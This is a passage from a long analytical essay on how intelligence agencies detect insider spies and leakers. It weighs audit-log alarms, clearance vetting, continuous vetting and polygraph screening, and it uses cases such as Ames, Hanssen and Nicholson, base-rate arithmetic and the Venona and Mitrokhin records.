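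None of the reports were part of the contractor's work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *CIA contractor suspected of leaking confidential Israel, Iran intelligence*. The evidence described suggests that investigators found this after they traced the articles back to the database logs and compared the reports with his job. An alarm may have alerted the CIA earlier, but the first article appeared in March, seven months before the arrest.

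The evidence about reading the newsletter is weaker than it looks, because Brinksman was helping the journalist with it and so had an innocent reason to read it. A leaker who read it only at home would also not have been among the six. It therefore matters more whether anyone else opened all five reports. The statement covers reports and articles together, so it does not show whether anyone did.

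Gosztola (2026) reports in *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack* that the FBI counted more than 800 calls or attempted calls between the two in 2026. That is nearly three a day, so a call on the same day that he opened a report means little. More specifically, the affidavit alleges that he opened reports, left the secure area, fetched his phone from his car and called her with his notes before going back to work. This sequence would be much harder to explain innocently if badge and phone records show it for several of the five reports. The FBI also cites a notebook on his desk with torn-off page corners, which is weak evidence because people tear paper for many reasons.

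### When nothing surfaces

In all these cases, investigators knew what had leaked. But most of the people on Herbig's list spied for foreign governments, which try to keep stolen documents hidden. If the documents never surface, investigators do not know which of millions of log entries to examine. Sometimes they can work from the damage instead. After the KGB arrested the CIA's sources in 1985, the CIA could have listed everyone who knew about them, but it did not do so until 1991.

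Even when a leak is published, investigators often fail to identify its source. The Justice Department opened 26 leak investigations between 2005 and 2009 but identified only 14 suspects in them. Affidavits make tracing look more successful than it is because the FBI writes them only when it has found someone to charge or search.

### Alarms that are meant to stop a theft

A live alarm has to work before anyone knows of a loss. Software compares each person's activity with a rule, such as a limit on pages printed, or with what that person and his colleagues normally do. If the activity breaks the rule or looks unusual, the software alerts an analyst, who has to decide before the person leaves the building whether to act.

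A limit on printing might have caught Regan but not Winner, who printed a single report. A rule against opening reports outside one's duties could have covered both, but somebody would have to define each person's duties precisely enough for software to check. This is hardest for technical staff, who often need broad access, such as Regan, who maintained a web page, Perez-Lugones, who administered systems, and Jack Teixeira, a computer specialist. Dale Bendler, a CIA contractor with daily access to secret files, earned about $360,000 from private clients while searching classified systems "like it was his own personal Google", according to a court record quoted in 404 Media's *Contractor Used Classified CIA Systems as 'His Own Personal Google'*.

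Logs are also less useful when someone copies documents by hand, as Laatsch did and as prosecutors allege Perez-Lugones did. Software can record that someone has a report open, but not that he is writing it down.

The case against Perez-Lugones is the closest example of a successful alarm. ClearanceJobs reports that his employer detected his activity, which led to the FBI's involvement. Even if that is right, the detection came late. Johnson alleges that the Washington Post had published four articles based on his material by the time the FBI stopped him on 8 January 2026. The affidavit describes his movements at work on 6 and 7 January in detail, including a trip home with a page of notes. On 8 January he allegedly opened another secret report and sent information from it to a reporter, and the newspaper published it the next day. If people were watching him live on 6 and 7 January, they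 had found a suspect but had not yet stopped the leak.

None of these cases provides a false-alarm rate, because court papers describe the person charged, not the colleagues whom the same software flagged and an analyst cleared. To judge how well the software works, an agency would need to count those colleagues and test how many staged thefts the software missed.

The false-alarm rate matters because the software tests everyone every day. Suppose it wrongly flags an honest person on one working day in 1,000. In the hypothetical agency of 40,000 people, that would produce 40 false alarms a day, or 10,000 in a year of 250 working days. An honest employee would have about a 22 per cent chance of being flagged at least once that year.

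The same software would be far more useful after a known leak. Once the first leaked report appeared in the press, the agency could concentrate on the 2,000 people who had already read it and expect two false alarms a day. If a second report leaked, and reading one was unrelated to reading the other, only about 100 people would have read both. False alarms would then fall to one every ten days, few enough to investigate each one thoroughly. If a spy's documents never surfaced, the agency would still have to sort through all 40 false alarms a day.

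## The record of clearance vetting

Clearance vetting examines the people who are given access to secrets, while audit logs record what they do with them. Officials look into a person's life before granting access and keep checking afterwards.

### What investigators check and how officials decide

The American clearance process has up to six steps, according to RAND. The employer makes a conditional job offer, and the applicant then fills in a questionnaire and often gives fingerprints. A first screening follows, which can lead to an interim clearance. The last three steps are the background investigation, the clearance decision and enrolment in continuous vetting.

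The questionnaire asks about homes, jobs, foreign relatives, debts, drug use and arrests, among other things. Investigators compare the answers with police, court and credit records. For a Top Secret clearance they also interview the applicant and people who know him.

An official called an adjudicator then weighs the results against 13 national guidelines, on subjects such as foreign ties, money, alcohol and the handling of protected information. The adjudicator considers how serious and recent a problem is and what the applicant has done about it, rather than applying a pass mark. A large debt that the applicant is paying off may therefore matter less than a small one he concealed. If doubt remains, the adjudicator should refuse the clearance.

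Clearance vetting can show that an applicant is in debt or has lied about a conviction, but it can't reveal spying that has not started. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) concludes from 150 cases that very few people apply for access intending to spy. A quarter of the spies in those cases had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they decided to try espionage. Robert Hanssen had been at the FBI for about three years when he first sold secrets, and Aldrich Ames had been at the CIA for more than two decades. Ana Montes is an exception, since she was already working for Cuba when the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her, and vetting did not keep her out.

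### From reinvestigation to continuous vetting

Agencies used to check for later changes by reinvestigating cleared people, typically every five or ten years depending on the job. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, concedes in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) that a problem could go unnoticed for years between investigations.

Some reinvestigations were also superficial. Hanssen had only one in his 25 years at the FBI, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that it consisted of little more than completing a checklist. The bureau reorganised its programme after his arrest. But by 2007 it had dropped interviews with neighbours and references in most cases, and the security officers who interviewed employees received only the questionnaires those employees had filled in.

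John Walker, the Navy radioman, avoided his reinvestigation by forging an entry in his personnel file to show that he had passed one, and the Navy left him in charge of its codes. An investigator might have interviewed Barbara Walker, who knew about the spying. She might have kept quiet, but Walker evidently thought the check was worth evading.

Forging such an entry would achieve much less today, because continuous vetting draws on records the employee does not keep. Computers regularly check criminal, credit and other databases and alert security staff to anything new. The government began moving people in national security jobs to continuous vetting in fiscal year 2020 and finished by the end of 2022. In June 2026 the Pentagon's security agency, DCSA, stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. Executive Gov reports that contractors' staff must still submit a new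 questionnaire every five years.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the last three months of 2025 gives DCSA's estimate that problems are now found three years earlier in high-risk jobs and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones. Those gains look rather large, because if problems arise at random times, reinvestigating every five years would delay their discovery by two and a half years on average, and every ten years by five. Late reinvestigations may explain the difference, since a Top Secret investigation took 411 days before the government cut its backlog. The estimate covers problems of every kind and does not measure how much sooner spies are found.

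The new system is also unfinished. In *Statement by Deputy Under Secretary of War for Intelligence and Security*, DCSA's acting director, Overbaugh (2026), told Congress that earlier leaders' accounts of the agency's progress had been "too rosy". He expects the computer system behind the reforms to be complete in fiscal year 2028. In its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026, the council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because of delays in improving continuous vetting.

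### Alerts and what follows them

DCSA continuously vets about 4.18 million people, according to its fact sheet *Personnel Vetting* (2025). The fact sheet also lists more than 2.6 million background investigations completed in fiscal year 2025, but Overbaugh's breakdown shows that about 1.6 million of these were quick checks of criminal history. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* gives figures on the work that alerts create.

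| Measure | Figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People DCSA continuously vets | About 4.18 million | Fiscal year 2025 | DCSA |
| Secret-level investigations | 426,400 | Fiscal year 2025 | Overbaugh |
| Top Secret investigations | 142,800 | Fiscal year 2025 | Overbaugh |
| Share of the whole vetted workforce enrolled | 78% | April–June 2026 | Performance Accountability Council |
| New actionable alerts | About 1.13 per 100 people per quarter | Late 2025 | Performance Accountability Council |
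| Pending investigations caused by alerts | 27,000, up from 9,000 | April–June 2026 | Performance Accountability Council |

The alert rate counts only problems that nobody had already reported. At that rate, 4.18 million people would produce about 47,000 such alerts a quarter, or nearly 190,000 a year.

Other agencies seem to count differently. Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that the Department of Homeland Security alone handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and took 13 days on average to review them. The department classed 92 per cent as low risk, 6 per cent as medium and 2 per cent, or about 10,000 alerts, as high.

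There seems to be no published count of the people who lost their clearances because of an alert, or of those whom investigators then suspected of spying. At a meeting in September 2026, contractors asked DCSA what kinds of alerts it was getting and how long it took to resolve them. The agency replied that it was still developing those measures, according to ClearanceJobs.

The published numbers may not be reliable either. The council acknowledges that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 86 per cent of agencies' data on vetting speed was inaccurate and that other measures had similar problems.

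### How often vetting supplied the first lead

Herbig and Wiskoff write that vetting "is not designed to identify ongoing espionage" and, as of 2001, had never done so. In at least six cases, officials screened people who were already spying and let them keep their clearances.

Vetting sometimes gathered useful information, such as the doubts about Ames's spending in 1991 and about Hanssen's money in 1996, but officials did not follow up on it. This was not the first lead in either case, because both agencies already knew they had lost sources.

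Continuous vetting has not visibly changed the pattern. Jack Teixeira, Asif Rahman and Nathan Laatsch all took secrets after the government had finished enrolling its national security staff in the program. The first leads on Teixeira and Rahman came from documents posted online, and the first lead on Laatsch came from a foreign government. Three cases is a small sample, and court records would not show an alert that led an agency to remove someone quietly. Still, none of the three men's known preparations, such as reading files, printing them or copying them by hand, would appear in a credit report or a police database.

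Many spies also held no security clearance when they began spying, including a quarter of the 150 that Herbig and Wiskoff studied. In Herbig's later data, 44 per cent of those who began between 1990 and 2015 held no current clearance. Part of the increase is due to the later list including more people who broke export laws and may never have needed a clearance. The uncleared group also includes former staff who sold what they remembered or had stockpiled. Officials had vetted those people once, but later checks limited to current staff would have missed them.

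### Why warning signs don't pick out spies

Four in five of the spies Herbig and Wiskoff studied had shown at least one of the problems listed in the adjudicators' guidelines. But the researchers warn that these problems cannot predict espionage, because so many honest people have them too.

Suppose 20 of four million cleared people are spies, and that 80 per cent of spies and 20 per cent of honest people have at least one such problem. Only the 80 per cent is a real figure. Officials who looked for these problems would pick out 16 spies and about 800,000 honest people. The chance that a person they picked was a spy would be about one in 50,000, which is four times the one in 200,000 for all cleared people but still far too low to be useful for choosing whom to investigate for espionage.

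The real contrast may be weaker still, because investigators and journalists search a known spy's life far more closely than an honest employee's.

The figures on foreign ties have a similar problem. Naturalised citizens made up 17 per cent of the spies, about four times their share of the American population. But agencies need people who speak foreign languages and know other countries, so the right comparison is with the cleared workforce, whose make-up Herbig and Wiskoff do not give. They do show that foreign ties affect how people become spies. Foreign services had recruited two-fifths of the spies with such ties, but only 6 per cent of the others. An adjudicator could therefore reasonably ask whether a foreign service might put pressure on an applicant's relatives, but the figures do not show how likely that applicant is to spy.

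### Financial disclosure after Ames

The Ames case led to two new financial rules. Under the 1994 law and a presidential order of August 1995, everyone with a clearance must give investigators written consent to obtain their financial and foreign travel records. Investigators can use that consent if they have credible grounds to suspect the person, if he has unexplained wealth or excessive debts, or if he had the opportunity to disclose secrets known to have been lost to a foreign power.

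The last of these grounds closely fits the CIA's situation in 1986. The loss of its sources would have justified examining the bank records of every employee who had known about them, without evidence against any particular person. The rule makes a mole hunt easier but limits searches to people connected with a real loss.

The second rule applies to people with regular access to especially sensitive material, such as codes or the identities of covert agents. The 1995 order requires them to report their own finances and those of their spouses and dependent children. This is screening, since it covers people nobody suspects.

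Agencies have published little about what these reports found. No known spy case began with a disclosure form, and the FBI did not require one from Hanssen, even though he stayed in his job for more than five years after the order. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that separate FBI offices handled unusual finances, failed polygraphs and security breaches, and that they had discretion over much of what they passed on to the unit looking for spies. A form that revealed unexplained money might therefore never have reached the people who could have compared it with a list of lost cases.

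Financial disclosure also does little to detect unpaid spies, who make up the majority of those who began spying after 1990. A paid spy can leave the money off the form. The omission would help a later prosecution, because a false statement is itself a crime, but it would expose him only if someone compared the form with his bank records or spending.

### The people who never appear in a spy file

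Counting the spies that vetting caught may be the wrong way to judge it. Some applicants whom officials refused might have sold secrets, and other people may never have applied because they expected an investigation. Herbig's list cannot include either group, so vetting could have prevented a great deal of espionage even though it produced almost no first leads.

The record is also consistent with vetting having prevented very little espionage. Walker's forgery and Hanssen's remark that real financial disclosure would have deterred him are evidence that spies care about checks, but both men went on spying. Removing people who already know secrets can even backfire, as it did when Edward Howard betrayed what he had learned at the CIA after it dismissed him.

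To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar people with similar access, some vetted and some not, and count the spies in each group. No government would leave people unvetted at random. The gradual move to continuous vetting between 2020 and 2022 made it more practical to compare people enrolled early with people enrolled late, but spies are too rare for this to work. In Herbig's data, about 1.4 people a year with current clearances began spying between 1990 and 2015. If continuous vetting covered half of the cleared workforce and halved the rate in that half, the whole workforce would produce about one known spy a year. Researchers would need around 70 to distinguish the effect reliably from chance, so the study would take more than 60 years, and it would count only spies who were caught.

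No such comparison seems to have been published for spying. Researchers could more easily study outcomes that happen more often, such as mishandling documents, but a system that prevents carelessness may not prevent espionage.

Interim clearances let people start work after a first screening, while the full investigation continues. DCSA made about 91,200 interim decisions for contractors' staff in fiscal year 2025, and Overbaugh plans to expand interim clearances at the Secret level. If DCSA published how often the full investigation reversed the interim decision, and why, outsiders could see what the slower and more expensive step adds. That matters to employers because the whole process now takes contractors' staff an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs.

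## Experiments and field records on the polygraph

A polygraph examiner questions the person directly, while background investigators rely on records and other people's memories. The main scientific study of the method is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The council, which advises the US government on science, began the study after a controversy over polygraph security screening. It found that 11 federal agencies used the test to screen employees, a practice that Congress had sharply limited for private employers in 1988.

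### Three ways of asking

The polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating, and usually blood pressure. Fear, surprise or anger can affect all of these, so no reading is unique to lying. Examiners therefore compare a person's reactions to different questions.

In the oldest format, the relevant-irrelevant test, the examiner might ask "Have you given secrets to a foreign government?" and then "Is today Monday?" A stronger reaction to the first question counts as a sign of deception, but an honest person may also find that question more alarming.

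The comparison question test is meant to solve this problem. The examiner compares reactions to the question about secrets and to one that should make almost anyone uneasy, such as "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" In theory, an honest employee worries more about the petty theft, because he can deny espionage with a clear conscience, while a spy worries more about the espionage. But an honest employee may also be frightened by a question that could end his career. The National Research Council calls the theoretical case for the polygraph "quite weak".

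In the concealed information test, the examiner instead asks multiple-choice questions about details that only the investigators and the guilty person should know. Suppose a defector has reported that a spy met his handler in Lisbon. The examiner reads out Lisbon and four other cities, and notes which one produces the strongest reaction. An innocent person has a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to Lisbon, and only a 1 in 625 chance of reacting most strongly to the correct answer in each of four such questions. The test could help in a mole hunt, provided nobody has told the suspects the details. It is useless for ordinary screening, where investigators have no known event to ask about.

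Before any of these tests, the examiner interviews the person and may try to convince him that the machine will catch every lie. Some examiners stage a demonstration for this purpose, sometimes using deception.

### What the experiments measured

The council accepted 57 studies, nearly all of which tested people about specific incidents. In a typical laboratory study, researchers had some volunteers commit a mock crime, and examiners then tried to tell them from the innocent ones. Many volunteers were students or military trainees, and the usual study had about 50 volunteers. The seven field studies used 582 tests from the files of police and polygraph examiners. Researchers used confessions or other strong evidence to judge who had lied.

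The council measured accuracy with an index that runs from 0.5, for guessing, to 1, for a perfect test. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's. It is not the percentage of correct results, which also depends on how strong a reaction counts as a failure and how many of the people tested are lying.

The National Research Council reports a median accuracy index of 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in field studies, which is far better than guessing. But when the cut-off was set so that about 10 per cent of truthful people failed, the share of liars caught ranged from 43 to 100 per cent across studies. Newer studies did not show higher accuracy than older ones.

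Both medians are probably too high. Laboratory volunteers had little to lose, and the researchers knew exactly what each had done. In the field, the test can help produce the confessions used to judge its accuracy. An examiner who sees signs of lying presses the suspect, who may then confess and so confirm the result. A liar who passes is less likely to confess, so his case may never enter a study.

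The evidence on screening is much thinner. In an experiment that Barland, Honts and Barger reported in 1989, examiners asked general questions, as they would in screening, and missed 66 per cent of the guilty. In a Defense Department study, the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, which the Energy Department used on its staff, caught about 85 per cent of liars and cleared about 78 per cent of truthful people. But when a truthful person failed, the examiner looked for another explanation for the reaction, and some of these people were then dropped from the study. Nobody looked for other explanations when liars failed, so the procedure made the test look more accurate than it was.

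Only one available study used results from real screening. It covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport, and the tests had an accuracy index of 0.81. The questions were about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use. Convictions and bankruptcies leave public records, so lies about them are much easier to confirm than lies about spying.

The council concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents are much more accurate than chance but far from perfect, at least for people with no training in beating them. It judged that screening tests are almost certainly less accurate, and not accurate enough to justify relying on them to screen federal employees.

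*Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, 2019) reviewed the research 15 years later, when supporters of the test were claiming an accuracy of 90 per cent or better. It found that the quality of the research had hardly changed and that the council's conclusions still stood. As of late 2026, no study seems to have tested a large group of real employees and then established, without relying on the polygraph, who had lied about spying.

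### Ten thousand employees and ten spies

The National Research Council illustrates the problem with 10,000 imaginary employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which it considers better than the polygraph can achieve in screening. The first four rows below are the council's figures, and the last two follow from them:

| | Set to catch most spies | Set to spare the innocent |
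|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |
| Chance that a person who passes is a spy | About 1 in 4,200 | About 1 in 1,245 |

The council's totals are roughly consistent with its simple statistical model, which gives about 1,660 innocent failures for the first setting, rather than 1,598. Rounding the accuracy index could explain the difference. Using a different index changes the total more. At the laboratory median of 0.86, catching eight spies would mean failing about 2,460 innocent people.

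The second setting classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but the agency would be right about 99.9 per cent of them if it simply passed everyone. The agency also learns very little from a pass, which lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245.

One spy per 1,000 employees is also a very high base rate. The council counts one major spy, Robert Hanssen, among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. Earl Pitts probably counts as a second. Even with two spies in 100,000, someone who failed the more sensitive test would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a spy.

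A failed polygraph is much more informative once investigators have a short list. About 40 CIA employees had access to nearly all the sources lost in 1985 and 1986. If one of 40 people is a spy, the test's more sensitive setting has an 80 per cent chance of catching him, but it will also fail about six innocent colleagues. Someone who fails therefore has roughly a 1 in 9 chance of being the spy, which reasonably justifies checking his bank records but not accusing him.

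Agencies that screen whole workforces seem to choose settings closer to the second column. The National Research Council cites a Defense Department report on 8,784 screening tests, in which 290 people, or 3 per cent, reacted significantly or disclosed something substantive. In the council's model, a test that fails 3 per cent of honest people would catch slightly under half of spies if its accuracy index were 0.90, and about a quarter if it were 0.80.

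Choosing the other setting harms some of the people tested. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers involved were in effect suspended for years. The harm may also fall more heavily on some racial groups. In one set of training examinations, truthful African Americans failed significantly more often than truthful white people. However, that result never appeared in an available research report, and a later set of 375 tests showed no reliable difference in accuracy.

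### Who passed, who failed and who was never tested

| Person | Polygraph | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Larry Wu-tai Chin, CIA | Passed while spying for China | A Chinese intelligence officer's information exposed him |
| Aldrich Ames, CIA | Passed in 1986 and 1991 while spying for Moscow | A colleague's tip, bank records and meeting dates exposed him |
| Ana Montes, Defense Intelligence Agency | Passed while spying for Cuba | An investigator matched her to a profile of an unknown agent |
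| Robert Hanssen, FBI | Never tested in 25 years | The FBI bought a file from a Russian source |
| Edward Howard, CIA | Made damaging admissions in 1983 | The CIA dismissed him, and he then betrayed its secrets |
| Harold Nicholson, CIA | Gave answers judged deceptive from October 1995 | The FBI arrested him in November 1996 |
| Sharon Scranage, CIA | Made admissions after a test in 1985 | She pleaded guilty to passing secrets to Ghana |
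| Brian Kelley, CIA | Passed; he was innocent | Investigators continued to suspect him |

The table can't give a success rate for the polygraph. Spies who passed are famous partly because their cases embarrassed the agencies that tested them, while an applicant who confessed to working for a foreign service might be turned away without publicity. The National Research Council notes that the polygraph records of known spies are classified, so outside researchers can't check them.

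Ames's first polygraph test while he was spying shows how an examinee can explain away a suspicious reaction. On 2 May 1986, he reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had "pitched" (tried to recruit) him. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Ames replied that he had been involved in pitches to Soviet officials, that a recent defector might have made him known to the Soviets, and that he worried about being approached in Rome. The examiner repeated the questions, judged him truthful and described him as bright and direct.

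FBI examiners looked at the same charts in June 1993 and also saw signs of deception about disclosing secrets. By then the bureau was investigating Ames, and one experiment found that examiners' expectations affect how they score inconclusive charts. The FBI's reading is therefore weak evidence that a better examiner would have caught him. His reaction to the question about recruitment is stronger evidence, because the original examiner noticed it without knowing that Ames was a spy.

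People who are not spies can also have trouble with the polygraph. The CIA officer whose unexplained money came from his spouse's inheritance had struggled with routine polygraph tests for years, although nothing he admitted in them concerned security.

Nicholson is the best public example of the polygraph helping to catch a spy. He had worked for the CIA for about 15 years when he took a series of tests. They began on about 16 October 1995, according to *Press Release 11/18/96* (1996), the official announcement of the charges against him. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Thankless Task of Catching a Spy* reports that the FBI said he came under suspicion after giving "deceptive" answers about hidden involvement with a foreign intelligence service. Investigators then compared his finances with his travel and his reports of official contacts, and found that he had wired $12,000 to a savings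 account the day after the last of four meetings with a Russian officer in Kuala Lumpur. He later pleaded guilty and received more than 23 years in prison.

If the FBI's account is complete, a routine polygraph test supplied both the first lead and the identification. As of 2001, no background investigation was known to have done that. But Spyscape's *Episode 109* attributes the first warning to a Russian source, who told the FBI in 1995 that there was another mole in the CIA. The CIA's director, John Deutch, declined to explain exactly what had first raised suspicion. He told reporters that several pieces of evidence, including the test, had appeared at virtually the same time, according to Deseret News (1996).

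Both accounts may be true, since a source could have warned of a spy without naming him. The polygraph would then have helped to identify Nicholson without supplying the first lead. Publicly crediting a routine test would also have been a convenient way to protect a source in Moscow. Either way, investigators needed the bank and travel records, because deceptive answers on a polygraph would not have convicted him.

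Scranage, a CIA clerk in Ghana, had given secrets to her Ghanaian boyfriend. Her polygraph test mattered because it led her to talk, so it is better evidence that polygraphs help interrogators than that their charts are accurate.

It is doubtful that testing would have exposed Hanssen. After Ames's arrest, managers in the FBI's national security division asked for random polygraph tests. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the bureau's most senior officials refused, largely because they feared false positives. Random tests might at least have worried Hanssen. But if he had taken three tests, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of catching a spy, he would have had about an even chance of passing all three. His real chance might have been better, because someone who stays calm during one test may well do so again.

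### Confessions and deterrence

Defenders of screening can accept much of this criticism of the charts. They argue that the examination makes people reveal things they would otherwise hide, and that the prospect of taking it deters some spies from applying. SECOM, the American intelligence agencies' security committee, made a similar case in a once-confidential report, citing attempts by foreign services to place people in the agencies and individuals who passed an ordinary background investigation before a polygraph examination revealed misconduct.

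The examples in the committee's report may well be genuine. The National Research Council heard many similar stories and did not doubt them, because other evidence had often confirmed the admissions. But the committee's report states that its sole aim is to demonstrate that the polygraph is effective. Such a report can show that the examination sometimes works, but not how often it fails or whether a skilled interviewer could have got the same admissions without a machine.

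The council found no evidence that people confess more readily to a polygraph examiner than to an interrogator with an inert machine they believe is a polygraph. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning job applicants to a real or dummy polygraph and counting the admissions. The results would show whether the readings help an interviewer get admissions. They would provide little evidence about catching spies, because very few applicants are spies and most admissions would probably concern drugs or careless handling of documents.

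Admissions can nevertheless have large effects. *CIA and the Polygraph* (Sullivan, 2017) reports that more than 100 CIA employees lost their clearances in the first year of testing because of information that came out during the tests. Word spread, and fewer people volunteered to be tested. This shows that people feared the test, but not that the fear deterred anyone from espionage.

The most direct evidence of deterrence comes from Ames. He told investigators that he might not have begun spying in April 1985 if he had known he would be tested the following year. His previous test had been in 1976, so he had some reason to think another test soon was unlikely. His remark supports frequent testing, although a prisoner's account of what might have stopped him is hard to check. He was frightened before the 1986 test, but he passed it and went on spying for almost eight more years.

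If the polygraph's benefits depend on people believing that it works, they should be smallest against a spy whose handlers have taught him its limits. People can deliberately alter every reaction that a polygraph measures, and some laboratory experiments suggest that liars can learn to pass. The council asked federal agencies for classified research on such methods but did not receive any. Training does not always protect a spy, as the case of Nicholson, an experienced intelligence officer, shows.

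Belief in the polygraph can also mislead the people running the programme. Council members met officials at several agencies, including the FBI, and concluded that many of them considered people "cleared" once they had passed. The examination is worse than useless if a pass leads security staff to ignore other evidence. A pass should not have weakened the suspicion raised by Ames's cash deposits.

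The Energy Department later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At the more sensitive setting in the council's example, that would reduce the number of innocent people who fail from about 3,200 to between 320 and 400. An employee who failed would be no more likely to be a spy than before, unless spies were more common among the employees still being tested.

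## Spies who were not caught, and what they do to the evidence

Most of the evidence about how investigators expose spies comes from the cases in which they succeeded, so survivorship bias may distort it.

### An example with 200 spies

Suppose a country has 200 spies. Half are careful people who keep no papers at home and hide their money well, and the other half are careless. Investigators eventually catch 10 per cent of the careful spies and 60 per cent of the careless ones.

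| | Careful | Careless | Share who are careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spies | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Caught | 10 | 60 | 86% |
| Never caught | 90 | 40 | 31% |

A researcher who studied only the 70 caught spies would find that 86 per cent were careless, although the true share among all the spies is half. Most of the spies still at large are careful.

Taylor and Snow were in this researcher's position. They were amazed by "the poor level of tradecraft, even abject stupidity" in many of their cases (tradecraft is the practical skill of spying). They acknowledged that an astute spy with good tradecraft might be very hard to catch.

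The bias also affects comparisons of detection methods. Suppose that, of the 60 careless spies who were caught, 50 were caught through their own mistakes. Sources inside foreign services exposed the other ten, and all ten of the careful spies who were caught. Mistakes then account for 50 of the 70 cases, or 71 per cent. An agency that relied on the method with the most successes would wait for mistakes and never catch a careful spy. The foreign sources produced only 20 cases, but they exposed one in ten of each group, counting the spies who were never caught.

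### Which findings to distrust

Any percentage of spies with a given trait may be biased, because it counts only those who were caught. Herbig and Wiskoff found that four in five spies had shown a problem listed in the vetting guidelines, but people with debts or drinking problems may be easier to catch. Figures on how long spies last also omit everyone who was never exposed. The omission is worse for recent years because some spies who will eventually be caught are still active, a problem known as right-censoring. Herbig found that 68 per cent of spies who began after 1990 were unpaid, but the true share may be higher because payment leaves traces.

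Undetected spies can also distort trends in the data. If investigators became better at catching young volunteers in the 1980s, the average age of recorded spies would fall even if the average age of all spies did not.

Other findings hold even if the caught spies were not typical. Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying, which shows that a spy can pass. His case also shows how investigators can compare a suspect's bank deposits with his meetings. The FBI failed to investigate its own staff during the hunt that ended with Robert Hanssen.

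Accounting for the bias makes some failures look worse. For example, background checks missed many spies who were later caught. If those spies were more careless than average, the checks probably did no better against careful spies, unless the checks kept some of the careful ones out without publicity.

### Venona's unmatched cover names

Archives that name agents regardless of whether anyone caught them offer a partial check. The decrypted Soviet telegrams of the 1940s are one such source. Benson reproduces the final count of cover names from an internal study by Howard Vincent:

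| Telegrams to and from Moscow | Cover names identified | Cover names not identified |
|---|---|---|
| KGB, New York | 221 | 322 |
| KGB, San Francisco | 67 | 75 |
| KGB, Washington | 7 | 8 |
| Military and naval intelligence, New York and Washington | 34 | 84 |
| All American offices | 329 | 489 |
| Mexico City and London | 85 | 108 |

Analysts never matched about 60 per cent of the cover names on the American lines to a person. But not every cover name stood for a spy. KAPITAN was President Roosevelt, and many names belonged to Soviet intelligence officers. Some people had more than one cover name. According to the NSA history, most of the unidentified names in the New York KGB traffic appear three times or fewer, so investigators had little to work with.

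Benson estimates that 122 of the identified names on the American lines belonged to Americans secretly working for Soviet intelligence. Adding 23 agents who appear only under their real names gives 145. He guesses that the unidentified names would add another 100, for a total of about 245, but writes that a serious estimate would require putting the names and messages into a database.

*Venona*, by the historians Haynes and Klehr, counts 349 citizens, immigrants and permanent residents with covert ties to Soviet intelligence. Nearly 200 of them were still known only by cover names. That leaves slightly over 150 identified people, close to the 145 in the other count, so the two counts differ mainly in the number of unidentified people.

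A rough projection supports the higher figure. About 37 per cent of the identified cover names on the American lines belonged to American agents. If the same share of the 489 unidentified names did too, those agents would number about 180. This projection is too high if rarely mentioned names were more likely to belong to casual contacts, which is plausible.

American investigators probably failed to identify between 40 and 60 per cent of the agents mentioned in telegrams they could read. There were also agents whose names they never saw. Benson thinks the readable 1944 traffic from New York and San Francisco included almost all the KGB's cover names there. But the Los Angeles traffic was completely unreadable, and he would add at least 150 undetected names for London.

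Some spies, such as Russell McNutt (cover name PERS), were identified much later from notes on KGB files. The Wilson Center's *Index and Concordance to Alexander Vassiliev’s Notebooks and Soviet Cables* (2014) combines nine notebooks of such notes with the decrypted telegrams, and lists the person behind each cover name when known.

### What Mitrokhin's notes added

Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, secretly took notes on files covering 1917 to 1984. After failing to interest the Americans, he walked into a British embassy in a Baltic capital on 24 March 1992 and offered his notes. One of his envelopes contained details of 645 KGB agents and contacts, according to *The Mitrokhin Inquiry Report* (2000) by the Intelligence and Security Committee, which was made up of British parliamentarians.

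The notes gave Britain more than 200 leads. In its response to the committee, the government said that many concerned cases MI5 already knew about, but it didn't give a number. MI5 put most of the new cases in its two lowest categories of importance. Many other entries concerned people who were dead or had already been prosecuted.

The best-known person in the notes was Melita Norwood, codenamed HOLA. She had been secretary to the chairman of a British metals research association that did classified work on nuclear reactors, and she stayed in touch with the KGB until she retired. The public learned of her when The Times named her in September 1999. She had never been prosecuted, but MI5 told the committee that it had concluded in 1966, from Venona telegrams about a spy called TINA, that she had spied. According to a Home Office note, however, the earlier investigation ended "inconclusively".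 Both descriptions may be fair if MI5 was convinced but had no evidence it could use in court.

MI5 considered interviewing Norwood in 1993. Its legal adviser thought a prosecution unlikely to succeed, and she was very old. The case then "slipped out of sight" until 1998. The following year the Attorney General advised that it was too late to prosecute, because a court would regard doing so as an abuse of process. Norwood admitted to a BBC journalist in August 1999 that she was HOLA, but she was never charged.

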